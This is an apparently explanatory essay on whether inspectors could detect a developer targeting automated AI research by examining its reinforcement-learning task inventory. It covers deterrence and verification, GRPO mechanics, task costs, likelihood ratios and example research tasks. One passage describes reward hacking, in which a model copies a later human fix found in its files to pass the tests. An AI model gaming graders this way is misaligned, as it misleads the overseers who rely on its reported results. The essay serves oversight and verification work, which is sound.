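# Reinforcement learning environments as evidence that a developer is targeting AI research capabilities

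## What an inspector would be looking for, and how reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a stage of AI training in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training software adjusts the model to favour whatever scored well. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers build or buy RL tasks, and each task rewards a particular ability, such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet. A list of the tasks might therefore show an outsider which abilities a developer wants its model to have.

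Suppose two developers train equally large models on similar chips in similar buildings. One plans to sell agents that write and repair software for other companies, while the other plans to automate AI research by having AI systems design, train and improve later AI systems with little or no human work. Satellite images and chip purchases would look much the same for both. Would their reinforcement learning tasks differ, and could an outsider see the difference?

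### Why a rival would want to know

The question matters most to governments that fear each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a major power would sabotage another's project if it feared the project would produce AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. It might begin with espionage and covert tampering with training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and in the worst case fire missiles. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

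The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's use of AI systems to assist human researchers. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which its owner then copies 10,000 times. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. Even if AI development sped up only tenfold, a decade of it would fit into a year. A rival would have reason for alarm because the developer might lose control of the result, or might keep control and dominate everyone else.

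Sabotage of this kind must be targeted carefully, because a data centre that serves a chatbot to consumers can look a lot like one that runs a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and they suggest having an AI verifier do part of the inspector's job. It would read code and commands on site and release only a short verdict on compliance, so that no human inspector would learn trade secrets or classified material. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. Such a verifier could also read training tasks.

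Hendrycks and a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, later defended both the red line and the inspections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). One critic had objected that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that if this margin proved too thin, inspections could support earlier red lines. RL tasks are relevant here because a developer would presumably train a model to do research before handing the research over to it, so evidence of the training could arrive while there was still time to object.

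Other critics doubt that rivals can observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, lists four difficulties. Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that it had built cheaply. Progress may also come in bursts, faster than intelligence services can report it. There are a dozen or more American labs to watch, some of them spread over several sites. And spying can provoke a rival, since an agent who watches a project is well placed to steal from it. Arnold expects errors in both directions. The US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this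 for an attempt to reach superintelligence quickly, or it might miss a new kind of model altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without a policy of deterrence. That seems right, but it doesn't make a rival's progress easier to observe.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small and self-selected (182 people received invitations). Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model capable of such research, half expected companies to keep it in-house and only a fifth expected a public release. If companies did keep it in-house, outsiders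 could not learn of it by testing products and would have to look at the training instead. The interviewees disagreed about red lines. One forecaster complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it, and this objection would apply to a rule about training tasks, which would be very concrete.

AI developers have already moved some way towards the line between assisted and autonomous research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put Claude's share of its newly merged code at 80% in May 2026. In November the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently improved about twice as fast as in earlier years, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. People still direct this work, so it counts as assisted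 research, which is permitted. What outsiders can see of it can be limited, even when the developer invites them in. Anthropic had commissioned METR's report, but it redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Governments have not yet started inspections. In September 2026 the presidents of China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Ahead of the presidents' third meeting of the year, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not commit either country to slowing development, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with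 China* (2026) noted. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) goes further, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. But the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, points out that there is no agreement on which signals of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check limits on AI research, including a review of training data.

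### How the training works

In pretraining, the training software shows the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the token that actually came next. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can write a plausible continuation of a legal brief or a computer program. But pretraining scores only the prediction of the next token, so it doesn't check whether a program the model writes will run.

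Reinforcement learning (RL) scores the results of a model's attempts at tasks. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered accounts of current practice from 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that supply them with tasks. One standard task is fixing a bug.

An online shop's software might charge the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes. To turn this bug into a task, someone takes a copy of the code from before it was fixed, along with tests that expose the bug, and instructs the model to correct the discount calculation so that the tests pass. The model receives the code on an isolated computer, where it can open and edit files and run commands.

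The model then makes many separate attempts from the same starting point. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because the model picks each token partly at random, and small early differences affect what it does later. In one rollout it runs the tests, traces the wrong total to a function that takes the second discount off the original price, and changes two lines. In another it rewrites an unrelated file and stops.

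When a rollout ends, the grader runs the tests. Some of them failed before and should now pass. Others passed before and must still pass, which catches a fix that repairs the discounts but breaks the refunds. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

A reward on its own says little about how well the model did, because on an easy task nearly every rollout would earn a 1. Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) therefore compare the attempts at one task with each other. If rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

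Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When a fraction p of the rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has −√(p/(1−p)). A single success among 64 attempts has an advantage of about +7.9, so a rare success has a large effect on the model.

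The last step is to change the model's weights. For every token the model produced in a rollout, the software works out which small changes would have made that token more probable, and scales them by the rollout's advantage. This makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in successful rollouts and less likely to repeat what it did in failed ones. In the simplest version, every token in a rollout gets the same credit, whether or not it was sensible, and only repetition over many tasks separates useful habits from accidental ones. The developer throws away the repaired shop and keeps the model, which is now slightly more inclined to, for example, run the tests before changing the code.

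If every rollout fails, or every rollout passes, all the rewards equal the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested retiring a task when the pass rate reaches about 70%. So the tasks in use tend to be near the limit of what the model can do, and they change as it improves. An inspector who saw one week's tasks could easily miss the tasks used before or after.

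Graders also sometimes reward the wrong thing. If the task builder is careless, the shop's files may include later versions of the code, and the model can find and copy the repair that a human programmer made. The tests then pass and the model receives a reward of 1, but it has practised searching instead of debugging. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees named resistance to it as the most important mark of a good task. To determine what a task trains, an inspector therefore has to examine the grader and the files the model can access, as well as the instruction.

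### Environments, tasks and the inventory

The environment in the example is the sealed-off computer, including the files, programs and tools the model can use and how they respond. The task is the instruction and the grader. The grader is whatever turns an attempt into a reward. Here it is a set of tests, but it can also be a second model that marks the attempt against a written rubric.

Barber and Denain warn that the industry uses these words loosely. In the academic theory of RL, an "environment" also includes the reward rule and the range of starting positions, and a task is one starting position. Some companies call a single container with one task an environment, and others use the word for a whole collection. A replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often holds just one. A developer that declared 500 environments could mean 500 tasks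 or, at 200 tasks per environment, 100,000. An agreement that counted environments without defining them would therefore be close to meaningless.

A task inventory is more useful to an inspector. It lists every RL task in a training run, with its grader and the amount of training the developer did on it. The inspector needs the amounts because having a task does not show that the developer used it for RL. Developers also use the same tasks to test finished models and to collect successful attempts as worked examples for a model to imitate.

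### The argument in five premises

Someone who wants to read a developer's aims from its task inventory has to believe roughly the following.

1. Developers choose their RL tasks deliberately, as one would expect when a single task commonly costs hundreds of dollars.
2. An inspector can recognise an AI research task, meaning a task of improving the methods by which people design, train or run AI models, and can tell it from ordinary software engineering such as the discount repair.
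3. Commercial products do not need AI research tasks. A company that only wanted to sell coding agents would leave them out.
4. The ability to do AI research depends on training on AI research tasks. A developer could not reach it through ordinary programming tasks alone.
5. An inspector can see the whole task inventory, and the developer has neither withheld nor disguised any of it.

If all of this holds, an inspector can tell whether a developer is working towards automated AI research by checking whether the inventory contains research tasks.

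Accusing a developer requires different premises from clearing one. An accusation requires that the developer chose its tasks on purpose, that the inspector has identified them correctly, and that no commercial product explains them. A large enough sample of research tasks is sufficient, and it doesn't matter whether the developer could have reached the same ability another way. To clear a developer, an inspector must identify the tasks correctly, see all of them, and know that no other route to the ability exists. Inspectors will raise false alarms if coding products benefit from research tasks. They will miss real projects if developers can hide tasks or if ordinary coding practice also produces research ability. Arnold feared that counting chips would lead to the same two errors.

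The evidence can be useful even if the premises are not strictly true. Its weight depends on the ratio of the probability of finding research tasks at a developer that is pursuing automated research to the probability of finding them at one that is not. In a hypothetical case, an inspector starts out 20% confident that a developer is pursuing automated research, and 90% of developers with that aim have research tasks in their inventories. If only 5% of purely commercial developers also had them, the ratio would be 18, and finding such tasks would raise the inspector's confidence to about 82%. If 60% of commercial developers had them, the ratio would be 1.5, and the inspector's confidence would rise only to about 27%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how common research tasks are in commercial developers' training.

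The interviews by Field and colleagues give some reason to doubt that research ability needs its own training. Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a path on which AI systems first get better at programming and then move on to research, and a scientist at a leading company thought a really good programming model would have most of the ability needed for research. But 15 interviewees distinguished running experiments from deciding which ones are worth running, and they often expected the second skill to be harder for AI systems to acquire. If so, training aimed specifically at research could still be useful. These are opinions from 2025 and don't settle whether such training is needed.

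Even if an inspector correctly inferred that a developer was targeting AI research capabilities, that would not show that the developer had crossed the original red line. Hendrycks and colleagues object to AI systems that do research without people, and they treat systems that assist researchers as a separate matter. A model trained on research tasks could end up in either role. The form of the tasks does little to show which, because in a typical coding rollout the model works alone whatever its later job will be. It repairs the shop's discounts without help, even if a programmer will closely watch the finished product. How many people stay involved after training depends on how the company uses the model, which a list of training tasks doesn't show.

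## Why training tasks might reveal more about intent than pretraining data

Nearly every AI developer pretrains its models on text from the public web, whatever it plans to sell, but it has to build, buy or adapt RL tasks. The first premise of the argument is that developers choose these tasks deliberately, and that the tasks therefore reflect what they want the model to do. But a deliberate choice reveals an aim only if a developer with a different aim would probably have chosen differently.

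### How far a finding should move an inspector

Let T be the hypothesis that a developer is targeting automated AI research, and let E be something an inspector observes in the task inventory. The ratio that sets the weight of such evidence is called the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(E | T) / P(E | not T)

The inspector multiplies the odds of T before the observation by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the observation looks. If the inspector looks for E and does not find it, the ratio is instead (1 − P(E | T)) / (1 − P(E | not T)).

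The table uses illustrative probabilities, which nobody has measured, only to show how they combine. The inspector starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. One kind of evidence is machine learning engineering tasks, in which the model builds or tunes a machine learning model for a given problem, such as predicting house prices. The other is tasks that use the developer's own pretraining code, such as making that code run faster.

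| Observation | Probability if targeting automated research | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Inspector's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds machine learning engineering tasks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 25% |
| Finds none of them | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 4% |
| Finds tasks on the developer's own pretraining code | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 60% |
| Finds none of them | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 10% |

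Finding machine learning engineering tasks barely raises the inspector's estimate of the probability that the developer is targeting AI research capabilities, because most commercial developers in the example have them too. Finding tasks on the developer's own pretraining code triples that probability, since few customers would need a model that is good at that particular code. However, a lack of machine learning engineering tasks would be more reassuring than a lack of pretraining code tasks, because almost any developer with that aim would have some machine learning engineering tasks.

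An inspector who finds both kinds of task shouldn't multiply the likelihood ratios of 1.36 and 6, which would give a probability of 67%. Multiplying is correct only if the two findings are independent both among developers with the aim and among those without it. A developer that has built tasks around its own pretraining code almost certainly has ordinary machine learning engineering tasks too, so finding the ordinary tasks adds almost no evidence and the probability stays near 60%.

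The case for the premise is that P(E | not T) is low because tasks take money and effort to create, and commercial developers won't pay for tasks they have no use for. Most of the objections describe ways that probability could be higher than it looks.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000, though a few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. One researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said that contracts often reached seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $500,000 contract covers 500 tasks, and someone at the developer has to choose their subjects.

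Developers can also pay to keep a task from their competitors. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer that pays $5,000 for a task it could have bought non-exclusively for $1,000 presumably thinks the task matters to its strategy. Exclusivity therefore strengthens the case that the developer wanted the ability the task trains, but it doesn't show whether that ability is AI research or something else, such as accounting.

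Some buyers behave as though their purchases would reveal their plans. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis of the market, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that several developers mostly stopped buying from the data supplier Scale AI after Meta absorbed much of it, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain likewise give the secrecy of training priorities as one reason for building tasks in-house. Another reason is that developers have their own expertise in AI research. The secrecy supports the premise that training tasks reveal intent, but in-house development also makes research tasks among the least likely to appear in a supplier's records.

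Kourabi and Patel write that RL is "not like pre-training where everyone had access to the same data." They think anyone who wants to understand a developer's strategy should study what it buys. OpenAI, for example, bought replicas of hundreds of websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train and develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. Anyone who had seen those orders could have made a good guess at the product. Kourabi and Patel also say that Google DeepMind has sought environments for coding and computer use, especially ones related to machine learning. This is limited evidence that it is targeting AI research, since tasks related to machine learning may be of the common kind in the table.

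### What it costs to use one

A developer that buys a task must also pay for the compute to train on it. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from. In RL on tasks that a machine can check, the model may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, and if the model passes a tenth of the time, each grade carries just under half a bit on average.

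Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the bill for a demanding task. They assumed 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task five times over several training runs costs $2,400 in total. Mechanize concluded that a developer facing such a bill would be foolish to save money on the tasks themselves. The company sells carefully made tasks, so it stood to gain if developers agreed.

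*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 of computing for one hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to a dollar each. In the comments, Greenblatt objected that many tasks are small and that the prices developers charge customers can easily be three times their computing costs. Dividing by three would reduce Mechanize's $480 to $160. Greenblatt still expected developers to spend about ten times as much on RL computing as on environments. If that is roughly right, the cost of using tasks gives a developer a stronger reason to be selective than the cost of acquiring them.

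### Why tasks have to match the model

A developer that uses group-based methods such as GRPO wastes its computing whenever all the attempts at a task earn the same reward. Suppose the model solves a task with probability q, independently on each attempt, and the developer runs eight attempts. All eight succeed with probability q⁸, and all eight fail with probability (1 − q)⁸. The chance that the group gives no signal is therefore

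q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸

The chance that a group of eight attempts gives no signal is less than 1% at a pass rate of q = 0.5, 43% at q = 0.1 (almost always because every attempt fails), and 85% at q = 0.02. With 64 attempts, the chance at q = 0.02 falls to 27%, which helps explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%. The upper limit of about 70% that one of them suggested must have another basis, because only 6% of groups of eight give no signal at that rate. Presumably the model has less left to learn from tasks it passes that often.

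In practice, many groups of attempts teach the model nothing. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on randomly drawn maths problems, with eight attempts at each. Only 45.8% of the groups contained both successes and failures, so the model learned nothing from the rest. When a short trial run was used to predict which problems would become useful, and the model trained on those, the figure rose to 60.7% and accuracy on maths tests rose from 37.7% to 39.5%. For *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model for maths and web search, the developers ran 8 or 16 attempts per problem and replaced every group that gave no signal.

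A task in productive use is unlikely to be left over from an earlier project, because a person or a filtering program has established that the current model solves it only some of the time. But the filter selects tasks by difficulty, regardless of subject. It would be as likely to keep a repair to a shop's discount code as an AI research problem if the model solved each 10% of the time. A task's match to the model's level is therefore good evidence that training on it is current, but weaker evidence that the developer particularly wanted the ability.

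An absence of research tasks is less reassuring than it may seem, because a developer might want automated research and still leave out tasks that its model fails every time. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generated 555 machine learning research tasks and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 up to 256 attempts at each. GPT-5 never beat the starting solution on 195 of them, or 35%. Newer models would do better on these tasks, but they could still fail harder ones every time.

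The formula applies only to pass/fail graders. Many machine learning tasks are instead scored with a number, such as a model's accuracy on data it has not seen, and two attempts that both produce a working model will rarely get the same score. A developer has more freedom with such tasks, since even in a poor set of attempts, some are usually better than others.

### Developers choose pretraining data too

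Developers can also choose pretraining data to build particular abilities, so the contrast with training tasks is easy to overstate. For *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a model that runs on the user's own device, generic web text made up 59.2% of the pretraining mixture. The rest came from synthetic sources and sources aimed at particular abilities. The developers sorted samples of maths, code and web data into 64 clusters, estimated how useful each sample was, and trained small models on the candidate mixtures to see which did best. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar search over more than 50 groups of datasets, in which a program learned to predict how changes in the mixture would affect the model's later abilities.

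A pretraining data mixture can show what a developer was aiming at. In *LinMix* (2026), an automated method raised the share of programming data when the target was a coding test, and the share of maths and science when the target was a maths test. It lowered the share of maths and code when the target was ordinary language. But an older method, RegMix, arrived at similar mixtures for all three targets. How much an inspector could learn from a mixture would therefore depend on the method the developer used to set it.

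This objection doesn't change the likelihood ratio for RL tasks, but it raises the ratio for pretraining data above 1. I wouldn't expect that ratio to rise far, because developers want models that are good at code and maths whether or not they are targeting AI research capabilities.

A pretraining mixture also records only broad categories. A paper about training methods could help a model summarise, answer students' questions or do research, whereas an RL task rewards one particular result, such as a faster training program. RL tasks are probably better evidence of intent more because they are specific than because of any extra care developers take in choosing them.

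### When practice moves to an earlier stage

Developers also make the stages harder to separate by using an agent's attempts at tasks as data for earlier stages of training. They often do this in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller and more specialised collection. Kourabi and Patel report that developers keep the records of earlier RL runs and reuse them in midtraining.

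*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for midtraining two of NVIDIA's models. About 61% of the mixture was software repositories and proposed code changes, 20% was repeated pretraining data, and 10% was records of agents at work. The agent records came from more than a million attempts, including some at tasks that did not fit the later stages, and accounted for most of the benefit. In an early experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs, the model solved 59.7% of the problems without midtraining, 60.5% after midtraining without the agent records, and 63.5% after midtraining with them. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports going further, by running an agent on more than a million generated tasks and keeping the valid attempts for midtraining.

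A model can also learn to do research by imitating another model's work, without any RL, and an inventory that listed only RL tasks would miss this training. Cai and colleagues collected about 34,000 of GPT-5's attempts at their research tasks, kept the best 17,000, and trained smaller models to imitate them. The smaller models' scores on MLGym, a set of machine learning research problems, rose by 5.7% to 9.1%.

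In the worked example, suppose that half of the developers who would have used tasks on their own pretraining code in RL use them only in midtraining. The probability of finding such tasks in RL at a developer with the aim then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If nothing else changes, finding them raises the inspector's probability to 43% instead of 60%, and not finding them lowers it to 16% instead of 10%. An inventory that also covered midtraining and worked examples would restore the original figures.

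### When tasks are cheap

The argument that training tasks reveal intent depends largely on their being expensive, but some are now free. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* describes how the company put 23 open collections of tasks behind a single interface in July 2026. They hold about 365,000 tasks, of which roughly 198,000 are in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in command-line use. A developer can load any collection with one command. If an inspector finds 80,000 of these tasks in a developer's inventory, they may therefore reflect only one decision, or hardly any decision at all.

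Automatic generation has a similar effect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, used an AI agent to turn code changes from GitHub into 807,693 software environments. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, built 45,320 for $891,000, or about $20 each. They then spent another $576,000 running and filtering the environments, which left about 9,000 that they could vouch for. Including both expenses, each of those cost about $163, not far below the cheapest tasks in Barber and Denain's interviews.

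Free tasks also need work. When Prime Intellect checked one collection of 4,703 software tasks, only 2,232 passed. Some of the rejected tasks counted as solved before anyone had changed any code. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes training on 2,201,439 tasks in 147 environments. It reports problems with nearly all the open environments used, and significant work to repair them. Two million tasks are too many to pick individually, but someone had to decide that each environment was worth having. For large inventories, the environment or collection is therefore a better place to look for deliberate choices than the individual task.

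When a kind of task is cheap to obtain, a commercial developer is more likely to have it, which pulls the likelihood ratio for that kind of task towards 1. Prime Intellect's three categories do not include AI research, so a developer could adopt all of them without acquiring AI research tasks. But cheap tasks closer to research exist. Cai and colleagues generated theirs without human supervision, and *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a program that writes machine learning engineering tasks with datasets of only 50 to 200 examples, so that each attempt runs quickly. If such tools led 90% of commercial developers to include machine learning engineering tasks, instead of the 70% in the example, finding them would raise the inspector's estimate only from 20% to 21%.

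This objection can also apply to tasks on a developer's own pretraining code, even though no public collection contains that code. A developer could run a generator like Chen and colleagues' over its entire private codebase, from the billing system to the pretraining code, simply to get more practice material for a coding product. Kourabi and Patel believe that demand for private code is so high that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for it. If this raised the share of commercial developers with such tasks from 10% to 30%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 2, and finding them would raise the inspector's probability to 33% instead of 60%. An inspector would want to know whether the developer had singled out the pretraining code or had converted its whole codebase.

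### When the seller doesn't know the use

A record of the tasks a developer bought is weaker evidence of its intent than a record of the tasks it trained on, because purchases don't show how the developer used the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used the company's environments for RL and how much for producing worked examples. An employee at another supplier estimated that requests for RL outnumbered requests for testing finished models by 10 or 20 to one. The balance could be different for AI research tasks, because a developer worried about automated research has good reason to buy them to measure how close its models are to doing that research.

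A developer that isn't targeting AI research capabilities might still buy research tasks to test its models, so buying them is weaker evidence of that aim than training on them. Developers can also build research tasks in-house, so finding no purchases should reassure an inspector less than finding no research tasks at all.

### Why the share of training matters more than presence

Most of these objections concern whether a task is in the inventory at all, and they have less force against the amount of training a developer devotes to it. The computing for 64 long attempts at a task costs the same even if the task itself was free. At Mechanize's figure of $480 per task, one run over 100 demanding research tasks costs $48,000, which a large developer might spend without much thought, but a run over 100,000 costs $48 million. Computing used for research tasks is also unavailable for training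 on spreadsheets or customer service, so a purely commercial developer has a reason to keep the share of research tasks small unless they improve its products.

*Avalon-M1*'s developers built environments for machine learning and scientific research, but also for quantitative finance, and they added many other tasks to help the model generalise. They attribute their choice of main subjects to their team's expertise. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), by contrast, describes a training ground made up of machine learning engineering tasks, and its subtitle gives the aim as training a model "towards recursive self-improvement" in that field. Checking only whether machine learning tasks were present would not distinguish the two models, but the share of training spent on those tasks probably would.

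To judge how much of a developer's training goes to research tasks, an inspector should ask for the tokens or computing time spent on each kind of task. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) breaks its RL data down by ability and counts the prompts in each group, which is a natural approach but can mislead. For example, an inventory might contain 1,000 research tasks, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens, and 100,000 short maths problems, each with 8 attempts of 5,000 tokens. The research tasks would be 1% of the list but account for 32 billion of the 36 billion tokens the model writes, or 89%. It would also help to know how much of this went into groups of attempts that gave no training signal, since those cost money without changing the model.

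Even a correct figure for a subject's share of training tasks partly reflects how hard the subject is. In *DomainPilot* (2026), a method for setting the mixture of fine-tuning data increased the share of software data by 15% and that of command-line data by 25% because the model was learning both slowly. It cut conversational data by 8% because the model learned it quickly. A similar rule applied to RL could enlarge the share of research tasks at a company that had included only a few for variety. Before treating a large share as a sign of intent, an inspector would need to find out whether people chose it or a program raised it because the model did poorly on those tasks.

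## What an AI research task looks like

An inspector has to decide which tasks count as AI research before working out how much of a developer's training goes to it. The argument's second premise is that an inspector can do this. The extremes are easy to tell apart, such as repairing a shop's checkout and developing a new way to train language models. But many tasks fall in between, and they can use the same files, tools and programming language.

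Software engineering, machine learning engineering and AI research tasks differ most clearly in what a perfect solution would improve. It would improve a program in software engineering, a predictive model for one problem in machine learning engineering, and a method for designing, training or running AI models in AI research.

### From repairing programs to building models

Grading the discount repair takes little hardware, because software tests usually run in seconds on ordinary processors. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how RL on coding tasks uses accelerators to generate the model's attempts and ordinary processors to run the code it has written. Accelerators are the specialised chips, mostly GPUs, that do the heavy computation in AI.

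Many machine learning engineering tasks come from Kaggle, a website that hosts competitions in building predictive models. *MLE-Dojo* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) turned more than 200 of these competitions into environments and set aside 150 for training. The model gets the competition's description, its data and an example of a valid entry. It can write and run code, check its results and look back over earlier attempts. The grader compares the model's predictions with answers the model has not seen, and a saved leaderboard shows how the result ranks against human entrants. Whoever runs the environment sets the time limit and the GPU and processor memory. Qiang and colleagues point out that software tasks are easy to collect from GitHub, whereas machine learning engineering tasks need carefully prepared datasets, which take more storage and computing.

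Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, used RL to train Qwen2.5-3B on 12 Kaggle tasks. The model was small enough that they could train a separate copy for each task, which took one to three days on eight A100 GPUs. In each attempt, the model wrote a plan and a program, a sandbox ran the program, and the score on hidden data became the reward. After training, the best of 128 attempts scored 22% better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that searched for solutions without further training. Because each copy practised a single competition, the result shows that RL works on such tasks, but not that it produced a good general machine learning engineer.

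### Improving the methods of AI itself

AI research tasks take several forms. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built two for RL in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Vals AI tests finished models on other tasks in its *Vals RSI Index* (2026), though a developer could train on similar ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how well models predict the results of experiments in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*.

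| Task | What the model gets | What the grader measures | Hardware and time per attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve pretraining code | Code that trains a language model with 124 million parameters | Loss on unseen text after a fixed training time | 8 GPUs for 25 minutes | Si and colleagues |
| Improve post-training | A GRPO program and a small maths model | Best accuracy on held-out maths problems | 1 GPU for a fixed time | Si and colleagues |
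| Improve on a published result | A basic training program and 800 MB of Wikipedia text | Loss on hidden text, compared with a 2019 paper's result | 1 GPU for 24 hours | Vals AI |
| Make a model better at finance | A model with 35 billion parameters, 27 sample questions and internet access | Score on 126 hidden questions | 16 GPUs for 30 hours | Vals AI |
| Improve an automated judge | A fixed model, with prompts and tools that the agent can change | Agreement with reference judgements on 24 hidden apps | No GPUs, 12 hours | Vals AI |
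| Predict an experiment's result | A description of the experiment, with or without past results | Gap between predicted and recorded results | No GPUs in the environment | Wang and colleagues |

The loss in the table measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In Si and colleagues' tasks, the model in training only proposes an idea in words, and a second model turns it into code. The idea can be anything from a different learning rate to a new architecture, but the code that measures the result stays fixed. Vals AI has an agent do the whole job, including choosing the experiments. In the finance task, for example, the agent can generate training data, imitate good examples or run its own RL.

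In another variant, the model has to reproduce the known results of a published paper, as in PaperBench, a benchmark that Cai and colleagues cite. In the improvement tasks, it only has to do better than the starting point, so the task builder doesn't need to know the best answer.

Current models can do some of this work. On Vals AI's Wikipedia task, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 0.823 bits per byte (a form of the loss), beating the paper's 0.85. On the finance task, Claude Opus 5.5 raised the model's score from 35.4% to 44.5%, while most other agents made no improvement. These tasks now seem to be at a useful difficulty for training the strongest models with RL.

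A model given a research task may not do anything most people would call research. Si and colleagues distinguish their tasks from machine learning engineering, which they say depends more on tuning settings and choosing input features than on developing algorithms. Yet when they had models search, without RL, for a better post-training method, the best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 carefully tuning a simple existing algorithm. This raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's 68.8% on the same problem in a Stanford course. About 41% of that model's ideas for the task were changes to settings. An inspector can see from the task that a better training method would earn a reward, but not whether the model will look for one by inventing an algorithm or by tuning an existing one.

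### Accelerators inside the environment

These tasks differ from other coding tasks mainly in how much compute grading takes. A test can show in seconds whether a shop's code charges the right total. But nobody can tell from reading a change to pretraining code whether it will produce a better model, so for every rollout the grader has to train a model with the change and measure the result. The developer therefore needs accelerators inside the environment, in addition to those that generate attempts and update the weights of the model attempting the task.

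If a group contains N rollouts, and each uses g accelerators for h hours, the environment needs

N × g × h accelerator-hours

for every group. Si and colleagues used 128 rollouts on their pretraining task, each with eight GPUs for 25 minutes:

128 × 8 × 25/60 ≈ 427 GPU-hours

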